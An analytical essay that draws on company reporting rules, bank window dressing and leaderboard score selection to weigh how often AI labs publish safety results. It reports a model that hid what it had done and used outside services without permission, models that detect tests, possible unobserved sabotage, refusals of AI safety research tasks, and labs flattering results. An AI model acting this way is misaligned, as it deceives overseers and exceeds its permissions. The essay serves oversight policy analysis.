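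In February 2020 the Singapore Exchange replaced its rule based on company size with one based on risk. Quarterly reports became compulsory only if a company's auditor had found a serious problem with the accounts, could not give an opinion on them, or doubted whether the company could stay in business, or if the exchange's regulator required them because it had concerns about the company. Other companies could report half-yearly, but still had to announce important news promptly.

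A large, stable company can easily afford quarterly reports, but its investors may learn little from them. A small company that is running out of money will find them harder to afford, but its investors have more to lose from a three-month delay. The new rule would require quarterly reports only from the small company, while the old one might have required them only from the large one.

The same idea could apply to AI models. A lab might report every six months on models that are far from any danger threshold and every month on a model close to one. It might also report more often after a serious incident, or while a model is unusually free to act unattended. The extra work would go where an out-of-date report could do the most harm.

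Such a rule would depend heavily on who identifies the warning signs. In Singapore, auditors identify most of them, and they examine every company's accounts at least once a year. AI labs mostly test their own models, so if a high score meant having to report monthly, a lab would have a reason to try less hard to bring out a model's abilities. Outside evaluators could reduce this problem if they had enough access and the lab could not easily replace them.

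Even with independent evaluators, the lab would need to keep testing its low-risk models. An auditor cannot warn about a problem that began last week, and a lab that tests a model once a year might not notice for months that an update had brought it close to a threshold. Reporting more often on riskier models is justified only if the lab checks the others often enough to notice when they become risky.

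### The American proposal

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports a year with one half-yearly report, Form 10-S, while still publishing annual reports. The new form would contain the same kinds of information as a quarterly report but cover six months, and an outside accountant would still review the accounts without fully auditing them. The form would be due 40 or 45 days after the half-year ended, depending on the company. Quarterly reporting would remain the default. According to Cohen, Downes and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, a company would choose half-yearly reporting by ticking a box on its annual report and could not change that choice until its next annual report.

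The SEC argues that no single frequency suits all of the roughly 6,000 companies affected. It also hopes that lower costs and fewer distractions for managers will persuade more companies to go public and stay public. It estimates that three quarterly reports cost a company an average of $330,000 a year and one half-yearly report $132,000, a saving of $198,000. MFA (2026), a trade group for investment funds, summarises the economic case for the proposal as $394 million a year in benefits against $159 million in costs. About 2,000 companies, a third of those affected, would have to switch to save $394 million at $198,000 each.

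Many companies would probably save less than the average. In a 2019 survey of companies listed on Nasdaq, quarterly reporting cost an average of about $335,000 per quarter, but a few companies with very large bills raised that figure, and the median was only $75,000. When Israel let small listed companies switch to half-yearly reports, those that switched paid 16 percent less in annual audit fees, according to a 2021 study that the SEC cites.

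The SEC is less confident that the change would reduce short-termism. It doubts that less frequent reports would have much effect on projects that take five or ten years to pay off, and says managers' pay and the earnings forecasts companies issue may matter more. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group, also found the benefits unclear. Its comment letter called the savings minimal and recommended keeping quarterly reports (CCMR 2026).

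The SEC also argues that investors now depend less on quarterly reports because companies have to report important events much faster. In 1970 a company could file an event report, the 8-K, as late as ten days after the end of the month in which the event happened. Today it generally has four business days, and the SEC has added many events to the list of those that require a report. Shadow SEC (2026), a group that comments on the SEC's rules, replies that American companies still have no general duty to announce important news promptly, so news that isn't on the list can wait for the next regular report. Companies in Britain and the EU do have such a duty, so with half-yearly reporting they have less scope to hold back important news than American companies would.

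For AI labs too, a long interval between reports is safer if they also have to report important changes as they happen. If a rule requires them to report only the changes it lists, a lab could make an important change that nobody had thought to list and not disclose it until the next report.

Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, used AI models to classify the public comment letters on the proposal. By 8 August he had counted more than 170,000 original letters, and 99.5 percent opposed the proposal (Roland, 2026, *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*). When the SEC asked a similar question in 2018, only 43 percent of respondents opposed less frequent reporting (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*).

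People who write to a regulator are not a random sample, and most of the letters came from individual investors. A survey of 2,500 CFA charterholders, who are trained investment professionals, found a smaller majority against the change. Almazora reports that 62 percent opposed replacing quarterly reports with half-yearly ones, and about 70 percent opposed letting companies choose between the two. Companies tend to view half-yearly reports more favorably. In Nasdaq's 2019 survey, 75 percent of 183 listed companies thought that they or their investors would benefit from them.

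Academics also disagree. In November 2026 a group of professors at the Wharton business school concluded that the SEC had overstated the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understated its harms, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). One of them, Richard Lambert, co-wrote research on disclosure and the cost of capital that the SEC uses in its analysis. But two accounting scholars featured in Poole College of Management's *Do We Need Mandatory Quarterly Reporting?* want the quarterly requirement relaxed, partly because they expect this to reduce short-termism.

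By early December 2026 the SEC had not adopted a final rule.

### Which companies would report less

Cohen and colleagues expect many companies that switch to keep publishing their main quarterly results in some form, at least at first. They think smaller companies are the most likely to stop altogether. According to the SEC, smaller companies already publish a separate earnings announcement with only about 56 percent of their quarterly reports, compared with more than 90 percent for larger companies.

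The case for quarterly reporting also depends on the type of business. A biotechnology company with no sales may have little to report each quarter, and its investors care more about clinical trials. Property companies also argue that their business does not fit a 90-day cycle, according to the CFA Institute. Other companies would find it hard to stop reporting quarterly, because lenders often require quarterly figures and a company that wants to sell new shares or bonds may need recent accounts reviewed by an outside accountant.

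Some companies might also stop reporting because they have bad news. Economists have a standard argument that this should be hard to do. If only strong companies report, investors will mark down those that stay silent. The best of the silent companies will then gain by reporting, which makes the rest look worse, and so on until almost everyone reports. This process works less well when reports are expensive.

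Suppose companies' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and investors price each company that doesn't publish a report at the average value of all such companies. If companies worth less than *t* stay silent, that average is *t*/2. A company worth exactly *t* gets *t*/2 by staying silent and *t* minus the cost of the report by publishing, and these are equal when *t* is twice the cost. If a report costs 10, *t* is 20 and only the least valuable fifth of companies stay silent. If it costs 30, *t* is 60 and most companies do. Investors then learn less from a company's silence, because many decent companies are also staying silent to save money.

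This may help explain why so few British companies stopped. Their updates were short and cheap, so a company that gave them up could not easily have blamed the cost. American quarterly reports take much more work, so more companies might stop. Only 32 percent of the CFA charterholders expected companies to keep filing quarterly if given the choice. A full safety evaluation is also expensive, so an AI lab that skipped one could credibly say it was saving effort, even if it had something to hide.

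Under the SEC's proposal, a company could not switch to half-yearly reporting in the middle of a year because one quarter had gone badly. This safeguard is useful but incomplete, because companies make the choice in their annual report, which small companies can file up to 90 days after the year ends. By then the first quarter of the new year is almost over, so a company could have a good idea of its results before deciding whether to publish them. A lab that can choose its own timetable should have to commit to it before it starts testing.

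Different timetables would also make companies harder to compare. Suppose one supermarket chain reports quarterly and another half-yearly. In May, investors could see the first chain's results for January to March, but the second's latest figures would end in December. By mid-August, both would have published results to the end of June, and investors could compare them again. Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, warns that a system with more options may make the market less standardised. Rice Business' *10-Q rarely breaks earnings news so why keep it* points out that even a quarterly report with little news gives investors a record in the same form for every company. The article still favours letting companies choose how often to report.

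A company deciding how often to report has little reason to consider this loss, because it keeps the savings while its competitors' investors lose a useful comparison. A company that reports less often can even benefit from its competitors' reports, because its own investors can use them as clues to how it is doing. The SEC acknowledges that companies may therefore report less often than would be best for the market as a whole.

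The two supermarkets can still be compared twice a year because their reporting periods end on the same dates. AI labs could do something similar. Every lab could describe its models as they stood at the end of June and December, and labs that wanted to report more often, or had to because their models were riskier, could add March and September. Readers could still compare all the labs twice a year, provided the labs also ran some of the same tests.

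## Looking good on the reporting date: bank balance sheets and model leaderboards

If every lab described its models as they stood at the end of June and December, readers could compare the models, but the labs would also know which two days they had to look good on. Banks have long had fixed reporting dates, and some shrink their balance sheets for a few days around each one. A few AI companies have had a related opportunity on a public leaderboard, where they could test many versions of a model privately and show only the best. Reporting averages, publishing every score, or checking on unpredictable days works better than reporting more often, which does little about either practice.

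### Banks that shrink at quarter-end

Large banks borrow much of their short-term cash through repurchase agreements, or repos. The bank sells securities and promises to buy them back, often the next day, for slightly more. Because the loan is so short, the bank can stop borrowing on the last day of a quarter and start again the day after, so its quarter-end accounts show less debt than it usually has.

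Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, tracked daily borrowing from 2008 to 2014 in the main American market for repos, worth about $1.7 trillion. At the end of an average quarter, borrowing was about $170 billion, or a tenth, below its usual level. About two-thirds of that drop had reversed by the next business day. During the 2008 financial crisis, the same market shrank by only $76 billion.

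Nearly all of the quarter-end fall came from foreign banks. European banks borrowed $151 billion less than usual on the last day of the quarter. American banks normally borrowed almost as much as European ones, but they cut back by only about $11 billion, which could have been chance. Munyan's main explanation is that American banks had to report their quarterly average as well as the last day's figure, so a brief cut gained them little. The lenders do not seem to have caused the fall, because money market funds, which supply much of the cash, had about $20 billion each quarter-end that they could not invest.

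Banks have even more reason to do this when a small cut takes them below a threshold. Regulators require banks whose failure would do worldwide damage to hold extra capital. They score each bank on 13 indicators, using year-end data, and sort the scores into bands. A bank that moves up a band may have to hold extra capital worth 0.5 to 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, studied 70 large banks before and after these rules took effect in 2016. Banks near the edge of a band had behaved much like the others before the rules, but afterwards they cut their derivatives contracts by more at year-end. The rules led banks to cut contracts with a face value of about €30 trillion, though far less money was at risk. The cut was 5 percent of the world total and about half of the whole year-end fall.

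An auditor who checked these banks' figures would find them correct, because the banks did have less debt on that day. Lehman Brothers went further before it collapsed in September 2008. It recorded some repos as outright sales, which hid up to $50 billion at the end of each quarter, according to Munyan's *Short-Term Funding Markets and Systemic Risk* (2015). Rules against false reporting can stop what Lehman did, but not what the foreign banks did. Like the foreign banks, a lab could publish accurate results for a model that it had made more cautious that week. This might be easier for a lab than for a bank, which has to sell securities and buy them back. The lab may only have to edit the model's standing instructions or tighten a filter.

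### Averages instead of snapshots

Suppose a bank owes 100 on the first 89 days of a quarter and 80 on the last. A snapshot on the last day shows 80, but the daily average is (89 × 100 + 80)/90, or 99.8. To bring the average down to 80, the bank would have to owe 80 all quarter, and the report would then fairly reflect its debt.

Adding more snapshots helps much less. If regulators looked at the last day of every month and the bank cut its debt to 80 on all three days, the snapshots would still average 80, while the true average would be 99.3. Banks do seem to adjust for monthly dates, as the Federal Reserve (2025) reports similar behaviour around many month-ends in a note on the repo market. It also says that window dressing is older than the rule on bank borrowing that people often blame for it, so several regulations may be involved, and changing one might not end it.

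In 2019 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, told banks to disclose daily averages for repos and similar transactions. But it still used year-end data for its 2025 assessment of the most important banks. When it consulted on using averages in that assessment too, three industry associations (GFMA, IIF and ISDA) objected that daily or monthly averages would be a heavy burden. They doubted that banks were window dressing and recommended quarter-end figures, which banks can already supply.

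Quarter-end figures would solve only part of the problem. Naylor and colleagues cite a finding by Bassi and others that repo volumes at EU banks fall by about 12.5 percent at quarter-end and 25 percent at year-end. A bank that normally owed 100 and followed this pattern would report 75 at year-end. Its four quarter-end figures would average about 84, while its daily average would stay close to 100.

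A lab could produce an average by running a small set of safety tests every day on whatever version people were using, and doing the full evaluation less often. But an average can hide a short period in which a model was dangerous. If a model's safeguards withstood 99 percent of attacks for twelve weeks and 40 percent for one week, the average for the quarter would still be about 94 percent. The lab would therefore have to report its worst daily result as well as the average.

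### What finance chiefs would give up

Window dressing does a bank little lasting harm, because the bank can reverse the change within days. Many managers would accept more lasting harm to their companies, according to the survey of executives that the SEC cites. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, who ran the survey, first reported in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2004) that 78 percent "would give up economic value in exchange for smooth earnings". In the abstract of the version published in 2005, the same 78 percent "admits to sacrificing long-term value". The later wording describes something executives have done, not just something they would do. The earlier wording is safer to rely on and closer to the SEC's description of the survey. This kind of survey cannot show how much of the willingness comes from having to report every quarter.

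The executives preferred changing how they ran the business to adjusting the accounts. *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, quotes Graham as saying this surprised the researchers. The preference fits the behavior of the European companies that cut advertising or overproduced once they had to report quarterly. Auditors look closely at how a company counts its profit, but they don't stop it from postponing a useful project.

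Stricter rules for safety tests could have a similar side effect. If every lab had to use the same questions and grading, no lab could choose a flattering method, but labs could still spend their time training models for those questions instead of doing slower safety work. Labs that wanted their results to look smooth might also hold back part of a large improvement for the next report.

### Choosing the best of many versions

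Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard for AI models. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test several versions on the site without naming them and then choose which to make public. It counted 27 such versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. It found none from academic labs. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

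To see how much luck could affect a score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two scores were within each other's margin of error, and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. Arena is right about the margins of error, but a company that can publish whichever score is higher will benefit from that error.

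The size of the benefit is less clear. It was large in a simulation by Singh and colleagues. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a critique, reports an effect about a tenth of that size in a simulation with 50 identical submissions, and argues that the original result depended entirely on how much the scores were assumed to vary. The scores of identical submissions differ only by luck, but real versions can also differ in quality. If a company releases the version that scored best, users may get a better model, and only the part of its score that came from luck is misleading.

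Users gain nothing if the company releases a different version from the one it tested. Singh and colleagues warned that nothing guaranteed that the two versions would match. Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, requires a company to confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it intends to release. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the score until it has tested the public model.

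Arena's scores measure which answers people prefer, not which models are safe, but a lab can also run safety tests on several candidate models and publish only the results of the one that looks best. Suppose it has ten versions, each of which would withstand 90 percent of all possible jailbreaks, and tests each on a different random sample of 400. The standard error, or typical error from using a limited sample, is √(0.9 × 0.1/400), or 1.5 percentage points. At least one version will probably score above 90 percent because its sample happened to contain easier jailbreaks. The best of ten such scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true value, so the lab would typically publish a score of about 92 percent.

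| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 90.8% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 91.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 92.3% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 93.0% |

If the lab tested ten versions and published only the best result, it would seem to have cut successful attacks from 10 percent to 7.7 percent without making anything safer. It could also publish the lowest of ten scores on a test of dangerous abilities, where lower looks better, and understate the danger by the same number of standard errors.

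These figures assume that the errors are independent. If the lab gives every version the same questions, an easy set will raise all the scores together, and picking the highest score will inflate the result less. In a simple model like the one in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026), the excess is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between two versions' scores. Yang and Chen measured a correlation of 0.46 in one family of closely related models, for the kind of overall score that leaderboards use for ranking. With that correlation, the best of ten would exceed the true value by about 1.1 standard errors instead of 1.5.

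A reader who doesn't know how many versions a lab tested can't correct for this. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden versions there could be before a claim loses its statistical support. One third-place result on another leaderboard lost that support once they allowed for three. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions. For safety tests, a lab could also choose the best version and then test it again on new questions. In the example, the average score would go back to 90 percent, because the luck that got the version chosen would not carry over to the new test.

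### What more frequent reports would change

A lab can make its model more cautious for a reporting date and change it back afterward. More frequent reports prevent this only if the interval between them is hardly longer than the test. Suppose testing takes two weeks, each week of extra caution costs the lab one unit of revenue by annoying customers, and changing the model and changing it back costs one more unit. Being cautious only for the test then costs 3 units. If reports are 26 weeks apart, staying cautious throughout costs 26 units, so the lab has a strong reason to change the model back. With monthly reports, staying cautious costs about 4 units, so changing back is still slightly cheaper. Changing back stops saving money only if the lab reports every three weeks or more often.

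A lab can select the versions or tests that make it look best, and more frequent reports can leave it with fewer versions to choose from each time. A lab that makes 20 versions a year and reports twice can choose from ten for each report. If it reports four times, it can choose from five, and the average excess in the best score falls from 1.54 to 1.16 standard errors. But if the lab halves the number of questions in each test to keep up, each standard error grows by about 41 percent, and the excess becomes 1.64 of the original standard errors, which is worse than with two reports. Frequent reports therefore help against selection only if the lab can keep its tests the same size.

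A lab can also tune a model to a test it knows. Singh and colleagues varied the share of Chatbot Arena data used to train models, then tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of questions like those Arena's visitors ask. Raising the share from zero to 70 percent raised the models' win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but they gained little on other tasks. Tuning can be useful if the test resembles what people will do with the model, but a model trained to refuse last quarter's jailbreaks may still comply with new ones. More frequent reports make this problem worse if they reuse the same questions, because the lab gets more chances to learn what works. New or secret questions would help, though they make it harder to compare reports.

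### Checks that nobody can prepare for

A lab that doesn't know when a test is coming has to be ready all the time. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) works out when surprise inspections are better than scheduled ones. In its model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random, but effort makes it more likely to be high. Effort costs money, and only the firm knows how hard it is trying. The firm earns more when the public thinks its quality is high. A regulator can pay for an inspection, which reveals the true quality to everyone. The regulator can't fine the firm and must stick to its inspection plan. The paper looks for the best plan that keeps the firm trying as hard as it can at all times.

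Effort today helps the firm only if the quality it produces lasts until the next inspection. Let *s* be the rate at which the value of today's effort fades, both because quality may change and because the firm would rather have money sooner. Let *q* be the smallest fraction of that value that still makes the effort worthwhile. The two kinds of inspection then have to meet these conditions:

- fixed inspections every *T* years: e^(−*sT*) ≥ *q*
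- random inspections, on average *m* a year: *m*/(*m* + *s*) ≥ *q*

In one of the paper's examples, *s* is 1.1 and *q* is 0.55. Fixed inspections must then come at least every 0.54 years, or about 1.84 times a year, while random inspections need to average only 1.34 a year, 27 percent fewer. On a fixed schedule, the firm is most tempted to relax just after an inspection, so the next one has to be close enough to keep it working even then. As that date approaches, the firm has more incentive to work than it needs, and the excess is wasted. With random inspections, the next one is equally likely to come on any day, so the firm's incentive to work stays the same.

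Random inspections keep the regulator less well informed than regular ones. At an average of 1.34 inspections a year, there is about a one-in-four chance that a year will pass without one. At other times two may come close together, and the second will reveal little. If the regulator mainly wants to know the firm's quality, and the firm would try hard anyway, regular inspections are better. If the regulator also needs to motivate the firm, the best plan may be to leave it alone for a fixed time after each inspection and then start inspecting at random.

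Varas and colleagues find that random inspections are better when inspections are expensive, when quality takes a lot of effort, or when it doesn't last. The last condition fits a model's safeguards, which a lab can tighten before a test and loosen the next day. A model's knowledge of virology usually changes more slowly, and readers mainly want to know how much the model knows, so a regular schedule is better for testing it. A lab might therefore have dangerous capabilities tested on fixed dates and safeguards checked without warning.

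The theory leaves out some things that matter for AI. It assumes that inspections are never wrong, but a short surprise test of a model may give a misleading score. Varas and colleagues also expect that regulators who can impose limited fines would need surprise less. And a regulator that has promised random checks can save money by quietly making fewer of them, so it should publish how many it has made. A study of American workplaces that Varas and colleagues cite found 9.4 percent fewer injuries at companies that had random safety inspections than at companies that had none. It shows that inspections can reduce injuries, but not that surprise inspections work better than scheduled ones.

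A full safety evaluation takes weeks, so it is hard to run one by surprise. But a lab could keep a copy of every version it used, with its instructions, tools and filters. At the end of the quarter, an outside evaluator could pick a past day at random and test the version in use on that day. If the lab had been cautious on only 10 of the 90 days, the evaluator would have an eight in nine chance of picking one of the other days. The lab could still publish its report on a fixed date, and readers could compare labs if the evaluator picked the same day for all of them.

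## Reporting on release day: system cards and short testing windows

Labs publish most of their safety results on the day they release a model, a date they choose and prepare for. Readers therefore get the results at about the time they start using the model, and safety staff have a chance to stop a bad launch. But testers must meet a deadline the lab sets for commercial reasons, and outside testers have often had a week or less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that labs should report on a different timetable.

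### What testing before release can prevent

OpenAI dated the GPT-6 Astra system card 3 September 2026, the day it launched the model. The company gave a limited set of organisations access that day and ChatGPT's paying users access over the following days, according to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Most users could have read the card's results, or news about them, before they first tried the model. If OpenAI had reported only every six months, users might have used the model for months before any results came out.

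Outsiders can also see whether a lab is following the rule, because model releases are public and a missing card is easy to notice. Under event-triggered reporting, often only the lab's staff know that a report is due.

Testing before release can stop a launch. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). In tests, the model hid what it had and hadn't done, and it went beyond its task in other companies' services without asking permission. OpenAI could have announced the model at a conference on 29 September, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

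OpenAI stopped this launch because of the tests, and it could have done so without any duty to publish. But a lab that has to publish results on launch day must at least finish its tests by then, and its managers have to think about how a bad result will look.

### How long outside testers have had

A lab's own staff can test a model throughout its development, while outside testers usually get access near the end. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists how long some of them have had. An AI model compiled the list from system cards and other public documents, with spot checks and corrections. It includes these cases:

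| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | up to 7 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
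| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio is a nonprofit that tests what models know about dangerous biology. Half of the testers on the list had a week or less. Many labs don't say how long testers had, so the list may not be typical of the industry. Some testers may also have had less time than listed, because a tester who gets a model seven days before launch may have to finish several days before launch.

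Testers had more time with some earlier models. Chen inferred from the dates of the whole testing programme that OpenAI's outside testers worked on GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, though individual testers may have had much less time.

The European code of practice treats at least 20 business days (four weeks) of testing as appropriate for most of the large-scale risks and test methods it covers. METR came closest to this with GPT-5. It received a first version four weeks before launch, tested for three weeks and shared preliminary results six days before OpenAI released the model.

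More time is most valuable when testers have to design a new test. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo's preliminary tests found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, so good behaviour in these tests was weak evidence. Apollo decided it could learn little more without substantial further experiments that would have taken a long time to develop. It gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic told readers not to treat Apollo's testing as evidence for or against the model. Four weeks might not have been enough for those experiments either, but Apollo would have had time to attempt them.

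UK AISI learned more about Opus 4.6, finding that it refused 26 percent of the AI safety research tasks in the tests, compared with 62 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 60 percent for Opus 4.5. But UK AISI warned that its tests could miss sabotage that the model attempted very rarely, or only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

When a harmful behavior is rare, more computing power can partly make up for a short testing window, because testers can run many attempts at the same time. If a model sabotages one task in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, since (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 is about 0.05. A model that sabotages tasks only when there is strong evidence that nobody is watching is harder to catch, because testers first have to design a situation that provides that evidence.

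Outside testers also often test a different version from the one the public gets. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. Labs can test the final version themselves. In its 2025 comparison of eight labs, the Future of Life Institute recorded that four, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had done so in their last round of tests for biological or chemical risks.

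### Four weeks of testing for a monthly release

A month has about 21 business days, so a lab that releases a model every month and gives testers 20 business days has about one day to spare. In practice, it would need more than a month for each model. If testers took another week to write up their findings and the lab took a week to fix what they found, the process would last six weeks. For a release on 1 June, the lab would have to choose the version to test by 20 April, before it had released its May model. Anything it learned from users of the May model would come too late for the June model.

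The lab could keep improving the June model during testing. It would then have to restart the tests, delay the release or publish results for a version that nobody would use.

OpenAI released models about this fast in the autumn of 2026. Astra came out on 3 September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed later that month. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, gave safety results for an update to both. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, appeared on 26 October, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November. The last two were only 16 weekdays apart, so to give outside testers 20 business days with GPT-6.2, OpenAI would have had to hand it over before publishing the Terra results. A lab that develops several models at once can do this, but the testers then have to work on several at once too.

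Testers also work for more than one lab. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta also released models in the week that Astra came out. An organisation that wanted four weeks with each lab's model would have needed four teams in August. If all four labs released monthly, those teams would spend nearly all year testing and have little time to develop better tests.

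Labs could instead keep the four-week window for models that differ a lot from earlier ones. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that Chen quotes, says evaluators often need at least 20 business days for "substantially novel systems". For a small update, testers could repeat their existing tests in a few days. Labs would then have an incentive to call a model a small update, so the testers, who can compare it with the last version, should have some say in how it is classified.

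### Late and missing system cards

Labs have sometimes released models for people to use without a safety report on release day, saying that the model did not need one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until about three weeks later, having called the first release experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because, it said, the model was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced).

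Campsie and colleagues write that most leading models now come with some mix of benchmark results, safety evaluations, system cards and technical reports. OpenAI now publishes results even for updates, and its October 2026 document on Sol and Luna covers jailbreaks, prompt injection, mental health, false statements and deception.

Some evidence still arrives late. Anthropic's separate report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk is dated 10 February, five days after the model's release, according to the system card's change log (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI summarises outside tests in its system cards and supports testers in publishing more detail, but only after a review for confidentiality and accuracy.

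Release-day reporting is much rarer in China. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine of the 31 had results by launch, and the other 22 had them only later. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The companies may have tested some of these privately, and the count includes years when safety testing was less common everywhere.

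### Greenblatt's case for a different deadline

Greenblatt would prefer that reports not be due at release, even if every lab published a full system card on time. He argued this in 2025, mainly about mandatory disclosure of safety information, but he thinks it also applies to other safety requirements and to voluntary reports.

He expects release deadlines to produce hurried work. Labs are rushing to release models, and each release already involves a lot of complicated work. If a report can delay a release, managers will press staff to finish it on time even if quality suffers. Safety researchers may then use their time inefficiently, dropping other work for a few frantic weeks before each launch. Apollo's experience with Opus 4.6 fits this concern, although Anthropic did at least disclose that the testing was inconclusive.

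Greenblatt also thinks that most of the risk from AI comes from internal deployment. By the time a lab releases a model, its staff have probably been using it for a while, and someone could already have stolen it. A report published at release comes too late for those dangers. It may also give people the impression that a model is safe as long as the public can't use it. He worries that even people who know better might start to act as if release were the dangerous moment.

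METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains why the usual comparison with other products is misleading. Carmakers run crash tests and toymakers check for choking hazards before selling their products, because the main danger is to the customer. But an AI model can do harm while it is still inside the lab, for example if it attacks computer systems during a test.

In early August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It paused some internal work while it tightened safeguards and delayed the wider release (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*). OpenAI chose to disclose the possible danger almost four weeks before the system card came out, but reporting tied to release would have allowed it to wait.

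It is less clear how well labs protect models in internal use. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers who have written with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in October 2026 that labs have often not applied safeguards internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI reported in November that it had already been using GPT-6.2 internally with controls similar to those for outside users (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). System cards can therefore describe internal use, but usually only after it has begun.

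Greenblatt's remaining objection is that tying reports to releases leaves out models that are never released. If a lab cancels a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, it doesn't have to report on the model under this approach, even if staff keep using it. This would matter most if labs' internal models were far ahead of their public ones. Greenblatt gives the example of a gap of more than a year at the 2025 pace of progress, which could arise if labs became more secretive or AI greatly sped up their research.

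He would rather have labs report every quarter, or within a fixed period after each release, such as a month. He prefers quarterly reports, and thinks they should come more often if AI research itself speeds up. The quarterly report could also cover unreleased models that are clearly more capable than the public ones, once the lab has used them internally for longer than a set period. To reduce the burden, the rule could apply only above some capability level, and labs could delay disclosure by a few months to avoid revealing a coming product.

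For now, Greenblatt opposes making labs report before they start using a model internally. This would make the rush worse, and the requirement would be hard to define as training and internal use become more complicated. Labs would also resist describing models they had not yet released. He accepts that tying reports to releases could still be the right choice if nothing else works.

### When an older model's results can stand in for a newer one's

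With quarterly reports, a lab will often be using a model that its latest report does not cover. Readers then have to treat the results for an older model as evidence about the newer one. Greenblatt says this is reasonable only if capabilities improve gradually and the lab's safeguards have some margin. The safeguards should be strong enough for any model the lab has a reasonable chance of training in the next several months, ideally six.

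The size of the margin limits how long the interval between reports can be. Let *T* be the number of months between reports, *d* the months it takes to write one up, and *v* the speed of progress compared with today. Just before a new report appears, the old one describes the lab's models as they were *T* + *d* months earlier. If *m* is the margin, measured in months of progress at today's speed, the safeguards remain adequate only if:

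*m* ≥ *v*(*T* + *d*)

If labs keep a six-month margin and take one month to write up each report, quarterly reporting is frequent enough because it requires a margin of four months. Half-yearly reporting is too infrequent because it requires seven. If progress becomes twice as fast, quarterly reporting requires eight months and is also too infrequent, while monthly reporting requires four and is frequent enough. Greenblatt expects that labs could no longer keep a six-month margin if progress became much faster, so they would have to report more often.

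The formula assumes smooth progress, but a sudden jump in ability can use up the whole margin in one training run, whatever the reporting interval. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI discovered in August that Astra was significantly better at hacking tasks, so it added safeguards before continuing some of its work. OpenAI would have had less warning if it had relied only on results for its previous model.

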